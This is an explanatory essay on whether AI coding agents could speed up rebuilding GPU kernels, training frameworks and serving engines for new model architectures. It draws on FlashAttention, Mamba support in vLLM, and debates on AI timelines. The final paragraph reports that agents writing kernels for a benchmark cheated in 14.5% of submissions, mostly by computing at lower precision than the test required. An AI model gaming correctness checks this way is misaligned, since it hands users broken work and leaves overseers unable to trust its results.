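# Could AI coding agents shorten the rebuild of machine-learning infrastructure for a new architecture?

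## What a new architecture needs rebuilt, and how long that has taken

An AI architecture is the design of a model, including the operations it performs on its input, their order, and the rule by which it learns. Nearly all large language models today share one architecture, the transformer. Its central operation, attention, lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on every earlier token in the text. Engineers have spent years tuning software to run attention quickly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large models train and run. A new architecture, one whose main operations or learning rule differ from the transformer's, can reuse only part of that software. Engineers have to write or adapt the rest before the design runs well at large scale. The rebuild is all the work required to get from a promising small result to efficient training and serving.

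Coding agents, language models that write, run, test and revise code in a loop with tools, might shorten the rebuild. The hope (or the worry) is that work that has taken human engineers years would take months. The length of the rebuild matters because a company that finds a better architecture doesn't have to wait for new data centres if the design runs on GPUs it already owns. The delay between discovery and use at scale would then be mostly software work, plus the training run.

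### The layers of the stack

Kernels are the bottom layer of this infrastructure. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or several merged ones, on a GPU. It loads its inputs from the chip's large main memory into small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, computes, and writes the result back (*FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). Engineers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level platform for programming its GPUs, or in higher-level languages such as Triton.

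Two limits govern a kernel's speed. For NVIDIA's H100, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, give a main-memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Which limit binds depends on how many operations the kernel performs per byte it moves:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

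This is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in 2009. Studies of current chips still cite it, including *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). On the H100, the two limits meet at about 295 operations per byte. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1,365 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. Adding a constant to every number in a table takes only a quarter of an operation per byte, so memory bandwidth is the limit and the tensor cores make no difference.

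Memory limits most of the simple operations in a network in this way, and the standard remedy is fusion. For example, a table of numbers might fill 1 GB and need three steps that treat each number separately: multiply by a constant, add another, and set negatives to zero. If each step is a separate kernel, it reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, which takes 0.6 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so the three take about 1.8 milliseconds. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps while the number is on the chip, and writes the result once, which takes 0.6 milliseconds in total. The arithmetic takes little of that time. *ThunderKittens* (Spector, Arora and colleagues, 2024) puts the general-purpose units at a sixteenth of the tensor cores' rate, and at that rate these 1.5 billion operations would take about 0.02 milliseconds.

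Attention is harder to fuse. A plain implementation computes a table of scores between all pairs of tokens, writes it to main memory, reads it back to turn each row into weights that sum to one (the softmax), writes it again, and reads it again to form the output. The kernel can't compute the final weights in a row until it has the row's largest score and its total. Dao and colleagues solved this by processing each row in blocks and keeping a running maximum and a running total. When a new block raises the maximum from m to m′, the kernel multiplies the earlier total and output by exp(m − m′), so it never has to write the full table to main memory. In their test on a GPT-2 model, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations because the kernel recomputes some values instead of storing them, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

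The compiler sits above the kernels and generates them from a model description in a framework such as PyTorch. It can often fuse the three-step example without help. Horace He's *Building Machine Learning Systems for the Age of Really Big Models* explains why people at the frontier still find such compilers frustrating. Whether a fusion happens depends on whether the code matches one of the compiler's known patterns and on the results of its automatic tuning, and a compiler update can change the outcome. Attention is harder to fuse because the fusion relies on an algebraic trick. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng, He and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a pre-written attention template. The researcher writes a short function that alters the attention scores, and the compiler inserts it into a fixed slot in the template. This works for most attention variants, but not for layers that aren't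 attention.

The training framework runs the learning process. Current networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight (each adjustable number) should change. The framework derives this backward pass automatically for ordinary operations, but a hand-written kernel needs a hand-written backward kernel, which is often harder to write. In *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), the attention kernel uses two matrix multiplications forwards and five backwards. The team also had to write a second, slower version that gives identical results on every run, because parallel additions round differently when their order varies, which makes faults hard to trace. The framework also splits the model over thousands of chips and moves data between them. A layer that passes a running state along the text has to be split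 differently from attention, so this code changes too.

The data pipeline turns raw text into tokens, shuffles the data and feeds it to the chips. It depends little on the model's internal design, so it usually needs no rebuilding unless the new architecture takes input in another form, such as raw bytes or a continuous stream.

The last component to rebuild is the serving engine, which runs the finished model for users by batching their requests, scheduling them and managing memory. A new layer causes the most trouble in memory management. The KV cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token that attention has processed so far. The open-source engine vLLM allocates this cache in blocks of 16 tokens, which take about 64 KiB each in an example from PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025). Mamba, a well-known alternative to attention, is a state-space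 model, which compresses everything so far into a state of fixed size and overwrites it at each token. That state takes 2.57 MiB in the same example. The KV cache grows to nearly 200 times that size over 128,000 tokens, so Mamba uses far less memory on long sequences. But an engine built around small blocks of equal size can't easily accommodate one large block that keeps changing.

Other standard features also depend on the growing list. When two requests start with the same text, an engine can reuse the first request's blocks for the second. With Mamba, it can do this only if it saved a copy of the state at the right token. PyTorch's account of SGLang, another serving engine, describes a new cache for these copies, with separate records of when to discard states and when to discard blocks.

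### How new is new

How much of the existing infrastructure must be rebuilt depends on what the new architecture changes. Mamba requires relatively little rebuilding because it adds a new layer to a network that still learns by backpropagation. The optimiser, the data pipeline and most of the framework carry over. Engineers have to write the layer's forward and backward kernels, split the layer across chips, and modify the serving engine to handle its state.

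A new learning rule would require rebuilding different parts of the infrastructure. Suppose each layer updated itself from nearby signals, with no error sent back through the network. The forward kernels could stay, but automatic differentiation would be useless, and so would much of the code that stores intermediate values and adds up gradients across chips. Serving might not need to change if the weights stay fixed after training. But if the model keeps learning in use, each user ends up with different weights, and the serving engine can no longer run many users' requests through one shared copy.

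Some computations suit no current chip, such as sparse, event-driven ones in which only a few scattered units act at any moment. Good software can speed these up only so far, because a computation that nobody can express as matrix multiplication can use only the general-purpose units, which supply a sixteenth of the H100's arithmetic, and because scattered memory reads waste bandwidth.

| Layer | New layer, same backpropagation | New learning rule | Suits no current chip |
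|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | New, forward and backward | New for the weight updates | New, and far below the chip's peak |
| Compiler | Works, but misses the key fusion | Loses automatic differentiation | Needs new methods, perhaps a new target |
| Training framework | Small changes, new way to split the layer | Mostly new | Mostly new |
| Data pipeline | Unchanged | Unchanged unless learning is continuous | Depends on the input format |
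| Serving engine | New memory management | Unchanged if weights stay fixed | Mostly new |

The historical record is almost entirely about the mild case, and human rebuild times for the other two could well be longer.

### Four versions of FlashAttention

Attention has the longest history. The transformer dates from 2017 and FlashAttention from 2022, so transformers ran on slower attention code for five years, and GPT-3 came out during that time. A design can evidently reach large scale with software that runs well below the speed the hardware allows, provided the design works well enough to justify the expense.

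Tri Dao's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reached 225 trillion operations per second on each A100 chip in training, 72% of the chip's limit. The same code on the newer H100 reached at most 335 trillion, about a third of that chip's limit. *FlashAttention-2* forecast that using the H100's new instructions would make the code another 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Shah and colleagues achieved this speedup a year later with *FlashAttention-3* (July 2024), whose forward pass was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as its predecessor's and reached 75% of the H100's limit. According to Spector and colleagues, this came more than two years after the H100's release.

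The gain came from redesigning the kernel for the H100, which can move data and multiply matrices in the background while its other units work. Shah and colleagues had one group of threads compute its softmax during another group's matrix multiplication. In one setting, that scheduling alone raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, undid much of this. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the Blackwell B200 because, as PyTorch explains, the chip lacks the H100's matrix instruction. A direct translation would have been slow anyway, because the B200 doubled the speed of matrix work but not of exponentials. For one 128-by-128 tile of attention scores, with vectors of 128 numbers, the matrix work is 4 × 128³ operations. Each of the H100's processors performs 4,096 of these per clock cycle and takes 2,048 cycles;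 each of the B200's performs 8,192 and takes 1,024. The tile's softmax also needs 128² exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on both chips at 16 per cycle. The H100 can therefore compute the exponentials during the matrix work with time to spare, but on the B200 the two take equally long. Zadouri and colleagues made several changes, including computing some of the exponentials as polynomials on other arithmetic units, and reached 71% of the chip's limit in March 2026.

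Users did have fast attention on Blackwell in the meantime. NVIDIA's cuDNN library supported the chip early. FlashAttention-4's forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as one version of cuDNN, but later versions adopted many of the same techniques and matched its speed. Tuning is not finished. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report a further average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4. Coding agents now write kernels of this kind too, as in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026).

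Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that each new form of attention would need its own CUDA kernel, which would take considerable effort to write, and that the kernel might not transfer between chips. Both warnings have held up. Some of the effort was waiting, because engineers have to compile the kernel for every trial. FlashAttention-3's forward kernel takes 55 seconds to compile, compared with 2.5 seconds for its successor's.

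### Mamba, from paper to serving engine

Mamba is closer to a true rebuild, since the layer was new. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published it in December 2023. By October 2024, vLLM's release notes listed improved batching for Mamba and for Jamba, a model that mixes Mamba layers with attention. Adding basic serving support and training a sizeable model like Jamba therefore each took ten months at most.

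Efficient support took longer. According to PyTorch, the first Mamba lagged behind attention on GPUs because its parallel form used little matrix multiplication and so left the tensor cores idle. Dao and Gu fixed that in 2024 with Mamba-2, which adds more structure to the layer so that the work becomes matrix multiplication. This was a mathematical discovery, and it isn't clear that more programmers would have produced it sooner. On 5 December 2024 the contributor fabianlim (2024) proposed code that adapted the Mamba-2 kernels for vLLM. vLLM merged it nine weeks and 78 commits later. One problem was that the kernel splits text into chunks at points that may not match the boundaries between users' requests.

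Meanwhile, vLLM's developers were replacing the whole engine, V0, with a new one called V1. V0 had held Mamba's state outside the normal memory system, and users had to guess how many requests would run at once. The program crashed if they guessed too high and wasted capacity if they guessed too low. vLLM 0.9.0 still ran Mamba only on V0. For V1, the developers enlarged the attention blocks, to 672 tokens in one case, to match the size of the Mamba state. They then found that attention and Mamba layers laid out the same memory differently, so writing one request's state could corrupt another's cache. After that, they had to cut the overhead of launching Mamba's Triton kernels, which had made V1 slower than V0 at light loads.

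PyTorch announced full V1 support on 5 November 2025, 23 months after the Mamba paper. Systems serving many requests to transformers already routinely used separate machines to process the prompt and generate the answer. Hybrid models gained this option in April 2026, as Lucchesi and Hu (2026) report in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*. Their method works for Mamba-2 but not yet for the original Mamba.

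The work took about two years for Mamba and about two for attention on the H100, but "years" probably greatly overstates the labour involved. None of these sources gives engineer-hours, and the dates include time spent waiting for an idea, for enough users to care, and for an unrelated rewrite of the engine. The final stretch also improved speed less than one might expect. V1 raised throughput over V0 by 2 to 18% on a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model, though the gain reached 91% on a small IBM model. Much of the last year went into making support robust and adding features that transformers already had. All of this comes from the public record, and a company with its own engine and a strong reason to hurry may have moved faster.

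Code for an architecture can also run slower than the hardware allows because programmers lack the right tools. In October 2024, Spector and colleagues published kernels up to 8 times as fast as the best existing ones for state-space models, and up to 14 times as fast for linear attention, a related family that also keeps a fixed-size state. The small academic team that wrote them included undergraduates who had never used CUDA. The team used a new library of building blocks, and designing that library was the main work.

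The next design in the same family, Gated DeltaNet, took under a year to support in vLLM, compared with nearly two for Mamba. Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention layer with its own rule for updating the state, appeared in December 2024, and Qwen3-Next, a model that uses it, was running in vLLM's V1 by November 2025. vLLM took ready-made Triton kernels from the Flash Linear Attention library and reused the memory manager for mixed layer types. The work was probably faster because the shared parts had already been built for Mamba. In April 2026, Lucchesi and Hu still listed split-machine serving for this layer as work to be done.

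DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small "indexer" selects the earlier tokens to attend to, stays closer to the transformer, but the first software support for it also needed considerable work to finish. The release notes for vLLM 0.22.0 describe a "major hardening pass" for DeepSeek V4, with fused kernels for the indexer and the sparse attention, accuracy fixes, and work to bring support for AMD's chips level with NVIDIA's.

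### The hardware lottery

Rebuild time may also determine which architectures become known. The researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field took them seriously only decades later, after researchers had adapted GPUs, which were built for video games, to the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use.

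Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Chips favour matrix multiplication, so methods that use it do well, which leads designers to favour it more in the next chips. Ideas outside this loop have no support, so they attract no users, and without users nobody builds the support. They also acknowledge counterarguments. Richard Sutton holds that the methods that win are those that improve most with added computation, and deep learning has improved this way for years. A common platform also lets ideas compete on more equal terms.

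Mamba's history fits Hooker's account fairly well. The original layer ran slowly on tensor cores, and its inventors changed it to suit the chip. Less persistent researchers might have dropped the idea after the first disappointing benchmark. Nobody keeps a list of ideas dropped this way, so the size of the effect is very hard to judge. Dong and colleagues describe a "software lottery" for researchers whose attention variant lacks a fast kernel. Faster rebuilding would help these researchers directly, because they could test an odd design at a reasonable speed before deciding whether to drop it. It would help much less with a design that cannot use matrix multiplication, because that design would still have access to only a sixteenth of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

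## Three views on how far agents could shorten the rebuild

People disagree about how far coding agents could shorten a rebuild mostly because they disagree about what a rebuild consists of. Optimists see a long list of tasks that a computer can score, which agents could finish in months. Sceptics think writing code takes up only part of the time. A minority expects the next architecture to be so simple and cheap to run that there will be hardly anything to rebuild. Few of them were writing specifically about rebuild times, so comparing their arguments requires filling in some gaps.

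### Months: a reference to check against and a clock to beat

The optimistic argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the work in a rebuild is making a known computation run faster. A slow version already exists, so a program can check that the new code gives the same answers and time how long it takes.
2. Automated search works well where a program can score every attempt, and coding agents can now carry out the search.
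3. Agents work in parallel and through the night, so a company in a hurry can run more of them.
4. A rebuild that took human engineers years would therefore take agents months.

The slow version, which engineers call a reference implementation, is whatever code the inventor of the new layer used to get the first promising result. The agent writes a candidate kernel, runs it and the reference on the same inputs, and rejects it if the outputs differ by more than rounding would explain. If the candidate passes, the agent times it, looks at where the chip spent its time, and tries again. If each attempt takes five minutes, one agent can make 288 attempts a day, and fifty agents can make 14,400. Most would be useless, but a useless attempt wastes only some chip time and the fee for the language model.

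The clearest statement of this view is *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the SyFI lab at the University of Washington. It describes how the team took a first place in a kernel-writing contest without writing or editing any kernel code by hand. Their agents started in Triton, the quickest route to a correct kernel, and tested that version against a PyTorch reference. The agents then translated it to CUDA, ran NVIDIA's profiler and worked through the bottlenecks. In one mode, a person chose which bottleneck to work on next, usually in a single sentence such as a suggestion to use the tensor cores. In the other mode, the agent made that choice too.

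The team concludes that the human's job moves from writing the system to "defining what correct and fast mean for a given target". They expect the same to hold for a complete serving engine, and have built VibeServe, a system meant to generate one for a particular model, chip and workload. They reasonably describe the contest as "one data point". The organisers had done much of the defining before any agent started, by choosing the workloads and the scoring.

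Google's Vizier and similar systems have long tuned settings automatically, but they search only among options that a person specified in advance. A coding agent can rewrite the program itself. It can also read the result of an experiment, guess at an explanation, and design the next experiment to test that guess. Optimists therefore see no reason to limit the method to kernels. The same loop could tune a learning rate, find out why a training run went wrong, or compare two ways of splitting a model across chips.

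Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at Together AI, gives a reason to think that software can still get much more out of existing chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of an essay by Fu, puts the best current training runs at about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate in many cases, and inference (running the trained model) often below 10%. Fu uses these figures to argue against the claim that AI is about to hit a hardware limit. The training figure also means that a new architecture doesn't have to compete with perfect software. If transformers train at 20% of peak, a hasty implementation of a new design that reaches 10% is behind by a factor of two, and a large enough advantage in the design could make up for that.

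The inference figure probably overstates how much better code could help, because low arithmetic use in serving is often a hardware limit. To generate one token for one user, the chip reads every weight from memory and does about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) with each two-byte weight. That is about one operation per byte, while the H100 needs about 295 to keep its tensor cores fully busy. Even perfect code, running at full memory speed, would use about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. With twenty users in the batch, it would use about 7%.

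Fu doesn't claim that agents can do the work alone. Together AI's summary says current models can write fast kernels under human guidance. In the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a conversation with the researcher Tim Dettmers, Fu compares using agents to managing interns, who need clear context, sensibly sized tasks and a manager who knows the field.

The optimistic case is weakest in its claim that most of the work comes with a reference. Each operation has one, but much of the rest of a rebuild doesn't. For example, Mamba-2, a redesign of Mamba that suited the tensor cores, computes a different function from the original, so a search that rejected every kernel whose output differed from Mamba's would have rejected it. Someone had to decide that the original function wasn't worth preserving, and then train models to see whether the replacement was as good.

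The memory fault that vLLM's developers found is a different sort of problem because testing each type of layer separately would not reveal it. Attention and Mamba layers laid out the same memory differently, so one request's state could overwrite another request's cache. A test catches this only if someone thinks of running both types of layer together with several requests at once.

Optimists have a decent answer for serving. The slow code can run the whole small model as well as its separate layers, so an agent can run the new engine under heavy load and compare its answers with the slow code's answers to the same text. This helps much less with training at scale, because nobody knows in advance what error a new design should reach at a size where it has never been trained. A team can extrapolate from smaller models, but if the large model has a higher error than predicted, the cause might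 be a bug or the design itself.

### Writing code was never the slow part

Sceptics doubt that faster coding would shorten the project by much, because a lot of the time goes on other things. Mamba's two years included time spent waiting, which gives them some support. In *Better Wings*, the venture-capital firm GV explains why it backed a start-up that is looking for new ways to train AI, but it too says that a new paradigm takes "a world-class team years of grinding". Some of that grinding is presumably coding, but GV doesn't estimate how much.

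A formula makes the objection precise. Let T be the time that a rebuild takes without agents. Let p be the share of that time that goes on work agents speed up, and s the factor by which they speed it up. The work that agents don't affect still takes (1 − p) × T. The rest used to take p × T and now takes p × T / s. Adding the two gives the new total:

T′ = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run in parallel.

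If T is 24 months, about what Mamba and attention on the H100 each took, and agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast, then T′ = 24 × (0.4 + 0.06), or about 11 months. Even if the agents took no time at all, the other 40% would still take 9.6 months. To bring the total down to 6 months, the agents' share of the work, p, has to be above 0.75 however fast they are, and at least 0.83 at a tenfold speed-up.

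The table shows how many months of a 24-month rebuild would remain for other values of p and s. All of these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for a project of this kind.

| Share of time that agents speed up (p) | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.2 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.6 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

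Past a certain point, better agents help mainly by taking on more kinds of work. Starting from p = 0.6 and s = 10, doubling the speed-up to 20 saves about three weeks. Raising p to 0.7 saves about two months. A company that wants a fast rebuild should therefore care more about whether its agents can also debug a failing training run than about whether they write kernels ten or twenty times as fast as people do.

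The estimate also depends on the starting figure of 24 months, which comes from the public record and includes a lot of waiting. A company whose engineers could do the job in 12 months would need about five and a half months with agents at the same p and s. It would probably need less, because with the waiting cut out, code takes up a larger share of its time. So a sceptic could accept that a company in a hurry will finish a rebuild in "months" and still be right that agents only halved the time.

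The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another and that people carry out the same steps as before. Neither is quite true.

Engineers often write code during training runs. Suppose that 4 of the 14.4 months of coding in the example took place during runs that the project had to wait for anyway. Faster coding would not shorten those 4 months. It could shorten only the other 10.4, so the total would be 14.6 months instead of 11.

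Overlap can also favour the optimists. Suppose the 9.6 months that agents can't speed up include three two-month test runs, done one after another because engineers needed time between runs to write the next version. If agents write all three versions at the start, and the company has enough chips to train them side by side, the test runs take two months instead of six, and the total falls from 11 months to 7. But this works only if the team can decide what to test in the last run before seeing the results of the first two.

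Faster kernels also shorten the test runs. If the runs take up 4 of the 9.6 months, and the agents' kernels let the same chips train twice as fast as they otherwise would at that stage, the runs take 2 months.

When code takes less work to write, people also choose different steps. Much of the work of adding Mamba to vLLM went into fitting it into a shared engine that had to keep serving many other models. People share engines partly because writing one takes so much work. If agents could write an engine for a single model, as Kamahori and colleagues hope to do with VibeServe, a company could skip most of the fitting. A researcher could also ask agents for rough kernels for ten variants of a layer and drop nine of the variants before anyone tuned the kernels. The formula misses both effects because it includes only the time that agents save on steps people would have taken anyway.

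These replies don't refute the sceptical case, but they show how much it depends on assuming that the work outside the agents' reach is large and will stay large. Without a record of engineers' hours, p could plausibly be 0.4 or 0.9. Agents might take over some of the review, debugging and running of experiments that fall outside p today. They might also add to the human work, since someone has to check a lot of code that nobody on the team wrote. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

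### Little needs rebuilding

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a very different next architecture. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.) He thinks that large language models will never reach human-level general intelligence, and that some undiscovered and much simpler method will. His evidence is the human brain, whose cortex he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats across some 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, yet humans have learned to farm, do science and run companies with that one design, without anyone altering it for each job. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that today's models lack it and need enormous amounts of computation and engineering to compensate.

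Several of his predictions bear on how much software such a method would need:

- **Chips.** One consumer gaming GPU might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use ten H100s or so.
- **Labour.** Once the method is doing anything impressive, the step from there to superintelligence (an AI much better than people at working out almost anything) might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and development. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, which on his reading assumes millions.
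- **Tuning.** Nobody would sit through a year-long training run if they could first spend "a few months accelerating and parallelizing the algorithm". He expects people to do this early, while the method still looks unimportant.
- **Serving.** He doubts that anyone will offer such systems to users before superintelligence arrives, because every engineer working on a release could be making the model better.

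If all this is right, most of the stack would be unnecessary. Nobody would have to write a serving engine or split a model over thousands of chips. Kernels and the code for the learning rule would still be needed, but a small team could write them in months. Coding agents would make little difference, since Byrnes classes language models with PyTorch and Google search as useful tools for researchers.

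His numbers are roughly consistent. He says training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s can do about 10¹⁶ operations per second at their peak, so they would need about 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. They would need about four months at the 20% of peak that Fu gives for current training runs, and more than three years with poorly tuned code that reached only 2%. Tuning would therefore still matter a lot to a researcher with ten chips, but much less to a company with a thousand. The company could finish in about 12 days with the same poorly tuned code, as long as the algorithm spreads well over many chips, so a rich company could skip much of the rebuild by buying more chips.

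Commenters under the essay mostly expect slower progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people will build a weaker version of any new method before the full one, and will probably combine it with language models. He expects the method to work first at enormous scale. He estimates that training a superintelligence on a gaming GPU will become possible more than a year after someone uses a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple core implies a short project. Much of what makes language models work would fit in a 30-page guide, he writes, but getting this far still took many years of research and development.

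Greenblatt's point about scale matters most for the rebuild. If the first useful version needs a large cluster, its developers need efficient kernels, code to divide the model among the chips, and ways to recover when machines fail. If they combine that version with a language model that people already use, they also need a serving engine. The rebuild would then include almost everything that Byrnes's picture left out.

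Byrnes's main defence is that his critics start counting too early. He agrees that getting a new method to do something language models can't will take a lot of work, but his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work after that point. As a rough analogy, he compares language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt answered that this comparison suggests a year or two of progress with vast computing resources, which is very different from a small team with a few chips.

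Byrnes also starts counting well after the first promising small-scale result, which is where a rebuild begins. He says the speeding-up and parallelising would probably happen before his count starts, so his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years leaves out much of the rebuild. The "few months" of tuning is the more relevant figure, but he mentions it in passing and gives no estimate to support it.

Other commenters directly disputed the idea of a simple core. One argued that evolution built the brain in small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain's method may combine, say, twenty separate innovations, each of which could be hard to find. Byrnes replied that a system missing some of the parts would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete. Another commenter pointed to Mamba and several similar designs, which match transformers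 without clearly beating them, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Someone else answered that these designs may have a common limit because they all take the same approach.

Another objection is that the new method might not suit any current chip. The brain has a huge number of connections, many of them over long distances, and GPUs are poor at moving data in that pattern. If the new method needed such connections, one or two GPUs wouldn't be enough, however good the software was. The commenter who raised this took the supporting figures from OpenAI's o3 model and admitted that they were unchecked, so the size of the gap is unknown, but the possibility is real.

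Yarrow Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view from Byrnes. Bouchard writes that even if someone found a new paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working general AI within seven years. Byrnes replied within hours. He wrote that large language models were little more than a paper or two in 2018, and seven years later they could pass almost any written exam. He argued that the next paradigm could move even faster because it would start with far more computing power, better tools such as PyTorch and JAX (Google's framework for fast numerical programs), and "armies of experts on parallelization".

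Bouchard then objected that researchers in 2018 had frameworks available, since PyTorch was public by January 2017 and JAX came out in December 2018. Byrnes answered that he meant how much the tools had improved. His examples were PyTorch's compiler, which arrived in 2023 and can make code up to twice as fast, and open-source software for distributed training, saving checkpoints and monitoring runs. He added that he isn't a practitioner.

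The commenter titotal raised a bigger objection: the tools are presumably optimised for current AI, and the discussion was about what happens if current AI turns out to be a dead end. Titotal compared Byrnes's argument to claiming in 2020 that, since engineers had optimised Google search so heavily, the data handling for language models should be instantaneous. Byrnes conceded that only some tools would carry over, but wrote that people already use JAX for computations unrelated to deep learning. He also named Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and Kubernetes, which runs such packages across many machines. Both came out of the cloud-computing boom and later proved useful for deep learning. Bouchard accepted the point about Docker but thought it "much more dubious" that PyTorch would help with ideas outside deep learning, and didn't know whether it would help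 with unfashionable ideas within the field.

Mamba is at least a partial answer to that last point, since it was an idea of this kind and could reuse most of the training software. More generally, a tool seems to transfer better the less it depends on what the model computes. Docker runs any program, while PyTorch would lose much of its appeal under a new learning rule, and an attention kernel might be useless. Titotal's objection therefore holds for the software that took the most skill to write, and Byrnes is probably right about the tools for running and monitoring jobs.

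Flapping Airplanes, the start-up that GV backed, shares some of Byrnes's expectations but has taken a different approach to software. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company wants models that learn from far less data. It is considering new loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce) and might replace gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights. The company estimates that people learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models need. It raised $1 billion nine months after launching with $180 million, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*.

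Flapping Airplanes has also been building its own GPU software, which it calls a "megakernel" framework. A GPU normally runs a model as a long series of small kernels, and parts of the chip sit idle after one kernel ends until the next has loaded its data. A megakernel merges the series into one program. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes one that runs a whole forward pass of a small transformer. In a test with short prompts on an H100, it used 78% of the memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems.

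Ben Spector, one of the company's founders, worked on a larger version at Stanford. In *We Bought the Whole GPU*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) report over 22% more throughput than SGLang on Llama-70B, measured by the time to finish 65,536 prompts. They warn users that the release is research code.

Both results are for transformers, and both come from the teams that wrote the kernels. The founders claim much more for the new framework. They describe a single application that can train a model, serve users and run video games at the same time, and they expect the chip to be idle less often because it can mix work limited by memory with work limited by arithmetic. UA.News gives no measurements to support these claims.

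What a start-up builds in its first nine months is weak evidence about how AI will develop. Still, the people at this one might abandon gradient descent, and they evidently don't think existing software is good enough for what they want to do. That counts somewhat against the idea that little needs rebuilding. It also suggests that a company can do part of the rebuild before it has found the architecture, which the formula leaves out. A framework that can run a video game can't be tied very closely to attention. If it suits whatever the company discovers, the months spent on it won't add to the delay after the discovery, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will.

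### Where the views could be tested

Most of these disagreements depend on facts that people can check. The optimistic case holds only if agent-written kernels come close to the speed of the best human ones and stay correct on inputs that the tests left out. Agents must also be able to do this for operations with few examples to copy. The SyFI kernels were for linear attention and sparse attention, and public kernels for both existed before the contest. For a truly new layer, the only existing code would be its inventor's slow version. If agents do much worse on such layers, the optimistic case fails for the designs that need the most rebuilding.

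Sceptics and optimists also need to know how far agents can get with a whole serving engine or training system, where no single reference covers everything that can go wrong. This would show whether p can rise much above the share of time spent on kernels. Measuring whole projects would help more than measuring single tasks, because only whole-project measurements include the time spent on waiting and review. If p is near 0.3, a 24-month rebuild still takes about 17 months with perfect agents. If p is near 0.9, agents that are only ten times as fast as people cut it to under five months.

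Byrnes's view is harder to test because it depends on how much computation the first useful version of an undiscovered method will need. He puts its arrival "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Existing alternatives to the transformer can show how much software carries over when the change is modest, but not whether a method that learns in some other way would run on a gaming GPU.

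## How agents write GPU kernels, and how fast the kernels are

A coding agent works on a kernel much as an engineer does, by drafting, testing, measuring and revising, but it can get through hundreds of drafts in a few days. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example from Meta's advertising models, which compress a user's history of events with a convolution, an operation that slides a small set of weights along a sequence. Meta's agent, also called KernelEvolve, wrote a faster version of this convolution for the H100.

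### The loop

The work starts with a specification of the operation, the chip and the input sizes that matter. For this convolution, the main input size was 2,048 sequences of 200 steps, with 96 numbers at each step. Ordinary PyTorch code for the same operation is the reference. The language model writes a first draft in Triton, with documents about the chip in its prompt. If the draft doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and tries again.

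A draft that compiles then has to pass the correctness test against the reference. Meta's tolerance for the convolution amounts to

|draft − reference| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0005 × |reference|

so where the reference gives 2, the draft may be off by 0.0011. A loose tolerance invites cheating, because an agent can save time by calculating at lower precision than the task requires. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of kernel-writing problems from NVIDIA, rejected 14.5% of their agents' submissions for tricks, and this was the most common one.

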